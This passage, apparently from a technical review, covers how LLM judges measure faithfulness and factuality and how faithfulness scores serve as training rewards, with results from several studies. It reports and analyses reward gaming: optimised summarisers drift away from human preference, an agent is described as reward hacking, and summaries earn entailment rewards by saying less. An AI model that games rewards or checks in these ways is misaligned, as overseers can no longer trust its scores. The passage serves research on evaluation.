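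Neither method is tied to truth about the world. If the evidence is the document that the writer was given, the same steps measure faithfulness. Suppose a summary of the bridge article makes four claims:

| Claim | Evidence: the article | Evidence: reliable outside sources |
|---|---|---|
| The council shut the bridge over cracked cables (S1) | pass | pass |
| The bridge carries the coast road (S4) | fail | pass |
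| The mayor resigned over the closure (S5) | fail | fail |
| The bridge opened in 1931 (S6) | pass | fail |
| Score | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The scores are identical, but the two checks give different results for half of the claims, so the score alone does not show which property it measures.

The result also depends on how claims are split. S5 could become two claims, that the mayor resigned and that the closure was the reason. If the mayor had resigned because of ill health, outside sources would support the first claim but not the second, whereas the unsplit claim would fail.

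### Unsupported or false

The rule in step 3 can also change what a judge measures. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied this in open question answering, where a model answers from memory and a judge compares the answer with a short reference answer. They point out that splitting an answer into claims determines the unit of evaluation but not the criterion.

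Researchers who build hallucination detectors often use this kind of comparison to label answers as correct or incorrect. One published rule counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, based on the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, is above 0.3. For the answers Valjakka and colleagues collected, cut-offs between 0.03 and 0.07 best matched human judgement, because the answers were much longer than the references.

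They define two criteria for an answer a and a set of reference answers R:

y_faith(a, R) = 1[∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊭ c]

y_fact(a, R) = 1[∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))]

A value of 1 means "hallucinated". Under the first formula, an answer is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim c that the reference does not support. Under the second, at least one claim must contradict the reference or be a specific, checkable detail that is false. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris", the labels are:

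| Answer | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 0 |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | 1 | 1 |
| Lyon | 1 | 1 |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | 1 | 0 |

The criteria differ only on the last answer, which adds a true detail.

Under the second criterion, as in Maynez and colleagues' study, a true correction of the source, such as S7, still counts as an error. S6 repeats the article's mistake but would probably pass, because annotators consulted outside sources only when the reference did not settle a claim.

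Valjakka and colleagues compared judges with people using 300 questions from three datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers by the second criterion, and another independently labelled 300 of them. The annotators agreed on 271 of those 300 (kappa 0.808).

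### Seven judges and two prompts

Seven language models then judged the answers using different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and prohibited the use of outside knowledge. The correctness prompt distinguished between claims absent from the reference and claims contradicted by it, allowed true additions, and included a series of yes/no questions for the judge to answer.

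These are the results for four of the judges on Mistral's answers, of which the human annotator considered 147 sound and 153 hallucinated. In each cell, the first figure is for the faithfulness prompt and the second for the correctness prompt:

| Judge | Kappa with the human labels | Sound answers flagged | Hallucinated answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 → 0.619 | 144 → 40 | 0 → 17 |
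| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 → 0.626 | 117 → 32 | 2 → 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 → 0.706 | 28 → 24 | 18 → 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 → 0.218 | 65 → 2 | 43 → 117 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers. That may be close to the correct count under this prompt, because a reference of a few words supports almost nothing beyond itself, and most answers contained more than the reference did. An entailment classifier with the reference as its premise flagged 289 of the same answers.

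Given the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 163 answers. It agreed well with human judgements of truth, although the prompt had not asked about truth. The most likely explanation is that it did not flag harmless, true additions despite the instructions, but Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the two models differ. GPT-5.4 might be the better judge for a developer who wants strict faithfulness to the reference.

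### Criterion or prompt length?

The correctness prompt was longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, so GPT-5.4's jump from 0.021 to 0.619 combines two changes. To separate them, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured faithfulness prompt and a short correctness prompt, and ran all four versions with GPT-5-mini. The table gives kappa over all 900 answers, with the number of sound answers flagged, out of 499, in brackets:

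| | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 (266) | 0.305 (317) |
| Correctness | 0.714 (60) | 0.739 (56) |

For GPT-5-mini, changing the criterion from faithfulness to correctness raised agreement with the human labels (kappa) by 0.305 between the short prompts and by 0.434 between the structured ones. Adding structure made little difference to agreement under the correctness prompt and lowered it under the faithfulness prompt. The criterion therefore accounts for GPT-5-mini's improvement. It probably accounts for GPT-5.4's too, but that model did not go through the same control.

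Valjakka and colleagues then tested whether additions to the answers were causing the false alarms. They had another model cut the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted down to the core answer, without rewording anything. Human checkers rejected two of the shortened versions. In the remaining 138 pairs, the average length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

With the short faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9% of the original answers but only 23.2% of the shortened ones. Deleting the extra material cleared 45 answers and caused new false alarms in 4. One of the cleared answers correctly named Melbourne as the city on the River Yarra, matching the reference, but added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. Since 32 of the shortened answers still failed, additions explain many of the false alarms but not all.

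The study is strong evidence that wording matters when the references are a few words long, the questions are open, and all the answers come from small models. Judging an answer against long documents is quite different. The gap between the two criteria may be smaller there, because a long document supports many more details than a one-word reference.

The human labels also cover only the second criterion. A "false alarm" here means that the judge flagged an answer with no factual errors, but that answer might still be unfaithful to its source. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and for answers from retrieved documents. Testing a faithfulness judge would require human faithfulness labels.

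### Judges that overrule the reference

A judge can also make the opposite error, accepting or rejecting a claim because of what it learned in training when it has been instructed to follow the reference. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) came across this error in *Task Matters*, a study of how language models handle passages that contradict their own knowledge. They asked each model, in several wordings, which of two conflicting answers was right, and kept the questions on which it consistently chose the same one. They then gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with that choice.

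In one small test, GPT-4o judged 50 free-text answers against reference answers. Its average kappa with two human annotators was 0.79, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.90.

One disagreement concerned whether a person can treat a toothache at home. According to the passage, they can, using sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was only "Yes". The model's answer repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Users would want such advice rejected, but the task was to decide whether the answer matched the reference, and it did. With only 50 examples, the difference between 0.79 and 0.90 depends on a few such cases.

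In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on a larger scale, with 13 judges and four question-answering datasets. They replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one and wrote two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A judge that follows the reference should accept the wrong answer and reject the correct one. In a random swap, the replacement was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as another person's name. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer as the replacement.

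Here are four judges' results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted answers matching the swapped reference | Accepted true answers that no longer matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
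| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

A judge that followed its instructions would score 100% and 0% in the last two columns. GPT-4o rejected most answers of both kinds. Llama and Qwen accepted the true answer more often than the one that matched the reference, so they were partly grading truth even though they were told to grade agreement with the reference.

The judges could make the comparison, since accuracy hardly fell when Lee and colleagues used a judge's own mistaken answer as the swapped reference. Accuracy also fell more for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones, which models are less likely to have learned firmly. Both results suggest that the judge's own knowledge caused the drop in accuracy.

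Better instructions helped only in part. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss on the random SciQ swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased that loss to 66.2 points but reduced its loss on plausible swaps from 22.0 to 17.8. In one example, the swapped reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The candidate answer also named Russell, but GPT-4o described the reference as incorrect in its reasoning and rejected the answer.

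That example also shows a weakness in the design. A human marker who found Bing Russell in the answer key might assume a clerical error and refuse to follow the key. Plausible swaps more closely resemble an ordinary mistake in a document. GPT-4o's losses on those were smaller, from 8.4 to 22.0 points depending on the dataset.

Given their own results, Lee and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they call it a fundamental limitation of language-model judges. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points in any condition. On the random SciQ swaps, a version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason before answering reached 85.2%, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary version.

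Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be worse judges in this respect, but they tested models on answering questions, not judging answers. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate on implausible passages that contradicted its own knowledge than on passages that agreed with it. Lee and colleagues tested judging directly, so their result for GPT-5 is better evidence about judges. Neither study used long source documents.

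### Judges without a written criterion

Some judges receive no detailed criterion and just choose the best of several answers. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 reward models and language-model judges on sets of two to four research reports about the same question. The answer key came from detailed rubrics, which two other language models applied and human experts checked.

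Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong choices that three of the judges made on 20 difficult cases. In 63.5% of these choices, the judge relied on qualities that the rubric did not measure, which is not very surprising because the judges had to choose their own grounds for comparison. Two smaller groups of four errors each (7.7%) concern support and truth more directly.

Judges in the first group overlooked or tolerated missing or invented references. In one case, a report on neural networks had no reference list but gave precise details, including a "60.82% power reduction" and a mention of a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*. The competing report had 40 real references. Gemini-2.5-Flash noted that the first report's sources might be invented, but still preferred it for its specificity, including its precise figures, "even if the specific citations are not real".

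In the second group, a judge made the reverse mistake and rejected a true claim because of gaps in its own knowledge. Two reports gave the box-office takings of a Chinese film as 154.46 yi yuan, about $2.1 billion. Qwen3-235B read *yi*, which means 100 million, as a billion, so it converted the figure to $21.5 billion and called it fabricated. It did not object to the same figure in the competing report.

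These cases, four of each kind, show that a judge's overall preference can reward the appearance of evidence, though they were chosen from hard examples and are too few to show how common these errors are. A rubric should therefore have separate criteria for "cites a source" and "the cited source supports the claim", and the judge needs access to the source to check the second.

### Testing the wording and the reading

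A language-model judge may give an unexpected verdict because the written criterion is ambiguous or specifies the wrong property, or because the judge does not apply the criterion as written. These two causes need separate tests.

Developers can test the wording by having at least two people apply the criterion to the same examples, with the same documents the judge will receive and no further explanation. If the annotators disagree, the wording needs work. If they agree with each other but accept answers that the developer wanted to reject, the criterion is clear but measures the wrong thing. Comparing the judge with their labels is worthwhile only after these problems have been ruled out. If the judge disagrees with people who applied the same wording consistently, it is interpreting that wording differently.

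The examples have to separate the possible readings. These are the verdicts that four different rules would give on five of the bridge sentences:

| Rule the judge applies | S1, closed over cracked cables | S4, coast road | S5, mayor resigned | S6, opened in 1931 | S7, opened in 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source must support the claim | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| The source must not contradict the claim | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
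| The claim must be true | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Additions must be true, but the source overrides outside facts | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |

Each rule produces a different row, so a judge's verdicts indicate which rule it is closest to. A test set with only sentences like S1 and S3 (the false claim about four cables) could not distinguish the rules, because all four accept S1 and reject S3.

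An invented bridge is no use for finding out whether a judge overrules its source, because the judge knows nothing about it. The test needs real facts that the judge knows, and it could go like this:

1. Ask the judge a set of factual questions without any documents, in several wordings, and record its consistent answers.
2. For each fact, write three versions of a short document: one that states the fact, one that leaves it out and one that states something plausible but different.
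3. Pair every document with two answers, one giving the true fact and one giving the altered version.
4. Have people label the pairs using the written criterion.
5. Run the judge on all the pairs, and report its error rate separately for each combination of document and answer.
6. Repeat the run with a second wording and with a second judge, changing one at a time.

A judge that applies faithfulness should pass the true answer when the document supports it and fail it when the document omits or alters the fact. A judge that still accepts the true answer is relying on what it learned in training. Repeating the test with obscure facts that the judge did not learn shows whether the problem disappears when the document does not conflict with its training.

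Reporting the combinations separately is important because conflicts may be rare in ordinary data. Suppose 5 of 100 test answers correctly repeat a source claim that the judge would recognise as false. A judge that accepts only 14% of such answers, as GPT-4o did in the SciQ test, would still be about 96% accurate overall if it got everything else right. Averaging several judges, as FACTS Grounding does, reduces errors specific to one judge but not errors they all share.

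The set should also include long, realistic answers. Before their main experiment, Valjakka and colleagues tested all seven judges on six simple examples of the correctness rule, including a right answer with a true addition and one with a false addition. Every judge got all six right, but Llama-3-8B then missed 117 of the 153 hallucinated answers from Mistral with the same prompt. Even the three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on only 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or parts of words), but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

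## Faithfulness scores used as training rewards

Researchers began rewarding summarisers for entailment before anyone had shown that entailment classifiers could reliably tell good summaries from bad ones. Pasunuru and Bansal used such a reward in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018). A year later, Falke and colleagues found that most of the classifiers they tried were of little use for choosing between summaries of the same article.

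### Entailment by a reference summary

Pasunuru and Bansal trained a summariser on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Their entailment classifier had learned from photo captions and other short texts, and they used the reference summary as its premise instead of the article. Each sentence of the generated summary served as a hypothesis:

reward = average probability of entailment × (length of the summary / length of the reference)

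The second factor stops the summariser from getting a high reward for one very short sentence. As written, this factor has no upper limit, so with the same entailment score, a summary twice as long as the reference gets twice the reward of one that is the same length as the reference.

Pasunuru and Bansal justify using the reference summary as the premise by transitivity. If the article entails the reference and the reference entails the generated summary, then the article entails the generated summary. They also tried the whole article as the premise, but it worked less well, probably because the classifier had not been trained on such long texts.

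This reward can penalise faithful sentences. If the reference for the bridge article mentions only the closure, S2 (the monthly repair cost) should score as low as S5 (the mayor's invented resignation), even though the article supports S2. The reference may also contain claims that the article doesn't support. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) examined 20 cases from the same news collection in which people strongly preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary. Ten of those references contained information not in the article. These were some of the worst references, so the overall rate is presumably lower.

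The entailment reward raised the average entailment score of the summaries from 27.2% to 29.0%, but rewarding ROUGE alone raised it to 28.2%. Pasunuru and Bansal also asked crowdworkers to compare 100 summaries from their best model, trained on entailment and a weighted form of ROUGE, with those of an earlier system. The crowdworkers found the new summary more relevant in 55 cases and the old one in 34. However, "relevance" covered important content, correctness and lack of repetition together, so the result doesn't show whether the summaries became more faithful, a criticism Falke and colleagues also made in 2019.

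*Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (2019) likewise compared summaries of radiology reports with references, using a weighted sum of ROUGE and a factual accuracy score as the reward. *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization* (2021) instead compared summaries with their source, which was several people's answers to a question. It rewarded a summary for being entailed by those answers and added two rewards for covering their content.

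### Accuracy as one part of human preference

Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead trained their summariser's reward model on people's overall preferences. Labellers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and chose the better one in each pair. Their instructions listed accuracy third among six qualities, after how well the summary represented the post and how clearly it was written. The labellers had no fixed rule for trading one quality against another.

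The method worked well by its own standard, human preference. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those by the posts' authors. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries.

Labellers scored accuracy separately only in the evaluation, where they rated summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. The accuracy scale measured faithfulness to the post, so a summary that added any detail the post didn't mention, even a small or true one, could get at most 5. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) still uses nearly the same definition of accuracy in a prompt for judging summaries.

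The trained models beat the imitation-only models on all four scales, but the biggest gain was in coverage. One comparison shows how labellers can favour coverage over accuracy. A woman had written about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, and about problems with her bridal party. One summary mentioned both topics but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. Stiennon and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the trade-off, so it is not typical. But most of their training comparisons had only one labeller, so a close call like this would usually have been recorded as a clear preference for one summary.

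The reward model learned something about faithfulness. The larger reward model scored original summaries higher than versions with people's roles swapped 97.2% of the time. It was also biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher in 62.6% of cases, while human evaluators preferred it in 76.4%.

Optimising against an earlier version of the reward model at first produced summaries that labellers liked better. With further optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less, but the predicted scores did not fall. Eventually, higher scores were associated with summaries that people liked less. To limit this, the reward included a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

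### Entailment by the source

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) report the most thorough test of an entailment reward in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. Their classifier was the 11-billion-parameter model that came first in the *TRUE* comparison. It compares the article with the whole summary and outputs "1" for entailed or "0" for not entailed. The entailment reward is the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to "1", so it is zero when the classifier is certain that the article entails the summary and negative otherwise.

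The summariser starts as a model trained in the ordinary way, by imitating reference summaries. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it using two terms, which add up over a summary y of an article x to:

reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailed | x, y) + α × log [P₀(y | x) / P(y | x)]

P₀(y | x) is the probability of the summary under the starting model, and P(y | x) is its probability under the model being trained. The second term is negative whenever training has made the summary more probable. The weight α sets the size of the penalty for this drift. The formula doesn't use a reference summary, so the method can use articles that nobody has summarised.

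Here are three candidate summaries of the bridge article, with invented probabilities. "Drift" is how many times more probable the summary has become since training began:

| Summary | P(entailed) | Drift | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 0.1 | Reward, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor resigned over the closure. | 0.05 | 1 | −3.00 | −2.70 | −2.40 |
| The council shut the bridge on Monday over cracked cables. | 0.90 | 20 | −0.11 | −0.39 | −0.68 |
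| Repairs will cost £4 million and take six months. (copied) | 0.99 | 1,000,000 | −0.01 | −1.39 | −2.77 |

Without a penalty, the copied sentence gets the highest reward, which is the weakness Maynez and colleagues warned about. A perfect classifier would give a copy a probability of 1 and therefore a reward of zero, the highest possible. A good paraphrase could at best tie with it. In practice the copy has an advantage, because classifiers tend to give higher scores to sentences that share words with the source, as *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) also found. The entailment term also doesn't reward a sentence about the main event more than one about a minor detail.

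The penalty changes this because the starting model seldom copies. With α at 0.1, the paraphrase scores highest and the copy comes second. With α at 0.2, the copy scores lower than the invented resignation, so a heavy penalty can also preserve the starting model's mistakes. If the starting model already copied a lot, copying would involve little drift and the penalty would barely reduce its reward.

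### The results on XSum

Roit and colleagues ran their main experiment on XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the reference summary is the journalist's introductory sentence. They trained one version with α at 0.1 and another with α at 0.2. The second also sampled less varied summaries during training, so α alone does not explain the difference between them.

One comparison model was trained by imitation on a filtered dataset that excluded the summaries the classifier had labelled unsupported, about 40% of the total. Raters then judged summaries of 100 articles. Three people answered each yes-or-no question, and they were to answer "no" for even a slight fault.

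| Summaries by | Entailed, according to the classifier | Supported, according to people | Contains the important points | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Model trained on filtered summaries | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
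| Journalists | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

The classifier's figures cover the full test set. The human figures have a margin of error of about five points, but the gain from 27.3% to 56.6% is much too large to be due to chance. The classifier also worked far better as a reward than as a filter for the training data.

The classifier still accepts far more summaries than the raters do. For the version with α at 0.1, the classifier accepted 94.7% of summaries and the raters accepted 56.6%. This gap of 38 points is not in itself a sign of reward hacking, because the gap was already 37 points for the starting model.

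Training removed many of the errors that the classifier could detect and left the ones it could not. If the 100 articles are representative, the classifier must have accepted at least half of the summaries that people rejected before training, and at least 88% of those they rejected afterwards. Roit and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct errors that the reward does not detect.

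Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters considered unsupported. In 28 of them, the fault was a small addition, such as a name, number, place or job title. For example, one article mentioned a Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. They regard the title as true, but it counts as an error because the article does not contain it. The classifier had accepted most of these summaries. They suspect it relied on knowledge from its own training, as some language-model judges do. If so, the reward partly measured factual accuracy, although it was meant to measure faithfulness.

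### The cost in detail and originality

With α at 0.1, the model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference summaries, fell from 45.3 to 41.8. The drop is weak evidence of lower quality on XSum, because people found fewer than a quarter of the journalist-written references fully supported by the article. A summariser that stops adding unsupported details will match those references less often.

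The entailment reward increased copying only slightly. The share of summary words that also occur in the article rose from 69% to 75%, as one would expect if the model invented fewer names. A measure based on the length of copied passages rose from 0.79 to 0.98. Two earlier systems designed to improve faithfulness copied more, scoring 1.21 and 1.42 on that measure.

The summaries did become shorter, falling from an average of 21.7 words to 17.7. To see how they changed, Roit and colleagues studied 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict switched during training, mostly from "not entailed" to "entailed". They used the version with α at 0.2 for this:

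- In 27 cases the model had dropped a detail, such as a time, a place or the reason for an arrest.
- In 16 it had replaced the main claim.
- In 13 it had used vaguer wording. For instance, two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth".
- In 8 it had swapped one person or thing for another.

A model can therefore earn this reward by saying less. The raters in the main experiment didn't seem to mind, since they found the shorter summaries better at giving the important points. A much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries too much, to about half the length of the references. Under the same settings, summaries from models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters hardly changed in length.

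Roit and colleagues also trained a summariser on Reddit posts and compared it with the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had published:

| Training | Entailed | Q² score | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (Roit and colleagues) | 94.1% | 74.3 | 27.7 |
| Entailment reward (Roit and colleagues) | 99.4% | 77.6 | 26.6 |
| Human preference (Stiennon and colleagues) | 94.6% | 74.2 | 37.1 |

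Training on overall preference gave about the same entailment rate as plain imitation, with much longer summaries. The first column is biased towards the entailment-trained model because the same classifier supplied its reward. Q², the question-based metric, gives the same ranking apart from a negligible difference between the preference-trained and imitation models, but it also contains an entailment model. This comparison had no human ratings. The two research groups also started from different models, so this result doesn't contradict Stiennon and colleagues' finding that preference training improved accuracy over their own starting model.

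### Rewarding each step of reasoning

A language model that answers questions from documents often writes out its reasoning first, and that reasoning can misstate the documents even when the answer is right. In the human-labelled test set of *GRACE*, a benchmark for reasoning over supplied text, 49.5% of the chains of reasoning with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. Training that rewards only correct answers would reward these chains too.

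*GRACE* includes a training experiment on Qwen3 models of three sizes, using GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. One version of each model trained on a score for the final answer alone. Another also received a reward for the faithfulness of its reasoning steps, from a model trained on the benchmark's labels. Two language-model judges then measured the average faithfulness of the steps. In each cell, the first figure is from Qwen3.5-27B and the second from Gemma-4-31B:

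| Model size | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7 / 68.2 | 63.6 / 64.8 | 74.6 / 74.1 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 / 74.3 | 77.7 / 75.6 | 78.7 / 76.2 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 / 78.4 | 76.1 / 77.5 | 79.1 / 79.8 |

For the smallest model, rewarding only the answer raised the answer score (F1) from 17.7 to 39.1 on questions that require combining facts from several passages, but made the reasoning less faithful. Faithfulness also fell slightly in the largest model but not in the middle one, so answer accuracy and faithfulness do not always conflict. Adding the step reward gave the highest faithfulness at every size, though the two larger models gained only about one to three points over the answer reward alone.

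Part of this gain may come from models learning what the particular judges tend to accept. Three language models, including Qwen3.5-27B and a Gemma model, produced the labels behind the step reward. However, the answer scores, which do not depend on the judges, also improved, by 0.4 to 3.3 points over training on answers alone. This makes it less likely that the step reward taught the models only to satisfy a judge.

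### Search agents

In *Beyond Correctness*, an Amazon Web Services paper that first appeared in October 2025, Zhou, Feng and colleagues applied a similar reward to search agents. These are models that alternate between reasoning and sending queries to a search engine. The main measure compares each block of reasoning with the search results just before it. The reasoning fails if it contradicts the results, adds unsupported claims or ignores the results altogether. The last condition makes the measure broader than faithfulness as summarisation researchers define it, because a text that ignores its source may contain no unsupported claims.

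A large language model was too slow and expensive to judge every step during training, so Zhou and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on most of them to reproduce its verdicts. On 100 examples that one researcher labelled by hand, the smaller model agreed with the researcher 91% of the time (kappa 0.82).

The new reward had a weight of only 0.05, against 1 for a correct final answer. In preliminary runs, using it from the beginning had slightly reduced accuracy. Zhou and colleagues therefore rewarded only correct answers during the first pass through the training data and phased in the faithfulness reward over the next half pass. These are averages over seven sets of questions:

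| Reward | Correct answers | Reasoning faithful to search results |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.431 | 0.608 |
| Correct answers and output format | 0.436 | 0.363 |
| Correct answers, with faithfulness phased in | 0.447 | 0.697 |
| Correct answers and faithfulness from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 |

Rewarding the agent for using the right output format cut the faithfulness score by 0.245 without reducing accuracy. The agent often stopped discussing what it found and went straight to the next query, so much of the drop probably came from ignoring results rather than misstating them.

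Phasing in the faithfulness reward improved both measures. The gain in accuracy is small, but three repeat runs gave 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445, all above the original agent's 0.431. Zhou and colleagues describe the result in the last row as reward hacking, saying the agent concentrated on faithfulness at the expense of correct answers. The figures only partly support this, because accuracy was lower than with the phased schedule but no lower than without any faithfulness reward.

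It is hard to tell from these scores whether an agent gamed the reward, because the same 14-billion-parameter model produced both the reward and the faithfulness results. The trained agent may have found reasoning that the model wrongly accepts. The 91% agreement doesn't rule this out, because the hand-labelled examples came from the original agent. Human labels for the trained agent's reasoning, like the ratings Roit and colleagues collected, would show how much of the improvement is real.

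### Trained checkers and prompted judges as rewards

Roit and colleagues took their reward model directly from research on metrics, which seems to be unusual. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per year from each of two fields, evaluation metrics and reward models, between 2021 and 2025 and found that citations between them made up less than 10% of the total. This figure is approximate because he identified the fields by words such as "metric" and "reward" in the titles and abstracts of cited papers.

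To test whether this separation matters, Gehrmann used SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements about summaries in several languages. He gave language models the same instructions as the annotators and asked whether each summary was attributable to its article. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which were among the strongest available in 2025. A summarisation metric trained on data of the same kind had a correlation of 0.59 with the human judgements, compared with at most 0.50 for the prompted models.

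Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 89% of the summaries, whereas human annotators agreed with one another on 73%. The two models evidently rely on similar features of the text, so they probably share many errors.

Gehrmann also cites contrary evidence from Huang and colleagues, who found in 2025 that prompted judges could outperform dedicated metrics in similar tests. He concludes that it is unclear whether prompted judges have caught up with trained ones at judging attribution, and newer models may have changed the answer since.

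The trained metric also had the advantage of learning from in-domain labels, so it could pick up the annotators' habits as well as their standard of support. A developer may not have such labels, and the realistic alternative to a prompted judge is then a general entailment classifier. In Gehrmann's test, the prompted judges did better than a strong classifier of that kind.

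## Supported but incomplete answers

Faithfulness and factuality scores assess only the claims an answer makes, so omissions never lower them. Suppose a user asks what is wrong with the Alder Bay bridge and how long the repairs will take. The reply "The bridge needs repairs" is faithful and true, but it answers neither question. A refusal also passes, because it contains no claims to check.

### What coverage measures

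Coverage is the share of the information a good answer needs that the answer actually contains. To measure it, somebody has to list what is needed. Here the list has two points, the cracked cables and the six months of repairs. All three of these answers are faithful and true:

| Answer | Words | Claims | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge needs repairs. | 4 | 1 | 0 of 2 |
| The council closed the bridge on Monday. It needs repairs, which will cost £4 million. | 15 | 3 | 0 of 2 |
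| Engineers found cracks in two cables. Repairs will take six months. | 11 | 2 | 2 of 2 |

All three answers are relevant, in that they discuss only the bridge and its closure. The longest answer also makes the most claims, but it covers nothing the user asked about. Length and claim count are easy to compute, but a model can raise both by adding filler.

Coverage depends on the question as well as the document. If the user had asked about repair costs, only the longest answer would cover them. QuestEval similarly checks a summary's coverage with questions drawn from the source, but a summary has to represent the whole source, whereas an answer needs only what the user asked for.

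Support has to be checked separately from coverage. An answer that gives both points and adds an unsupported claim that the mayor resigned still has full coverage.

### FACTS Grounding and its filter

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Jacovi and colleagues, is designed to keep empty answers from scoring well. It has 1,719 prompts, 859 of them private. Each prompt combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as answering a question or writing a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. Human annotators wrote the prompts and avoided tasks that need expertise, mathematics or complex reasoning, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model keeps to the document.

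A response passes only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. This rule favours short answers even when no model is exploiting it. If each claim has an independent 98% chance of being supported, an answer with 5 claims passes 90% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 55%.

Jacovi and colleagues therefore added a filter. Language-model judges decide whether a response addresses the request, and a response they disqualify counts as inaccurate. In one example, the user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." An annual report would support that sentence, but it gives none of the reasons the user asked for.

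The filter is lenient because it disqualifies a response only if all three judges agree. Based on their error rates on a test set of 450 responses, the individual judges missed between 63% and 81% of the evasive ones. Filtering lowered models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The filter also gives a yes-or-no verdict, so an answer with one of five needed points may get the same credit as one with all five.

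### How much depends on the judge's prompt

To choose a prompt for checking support, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven templates on 402 responses that people had already labelled. These are four of the results for GPT-4o:

| Template | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers | 98% | 1% | 84% |
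| One verdict on the whole response | 94% | 1% | 85% |
| Label every sentence and quote the supporting passage | 32% | 17% | 81% |
| The same, with a second check of each sentence | 18% | 39% | 64% |

The same model passed from 18% to 98% of the ungrounded responses, depending on the template. For each judge, Jacovi and colleagues chose the template with the highest average of two F1 scores, one for grounded responses and one for ungrounded ones. Plain accuracy would have favoured the nearly useless templates. With its chosen template, GPT-4o still passed 32% of ungrounded responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56%.

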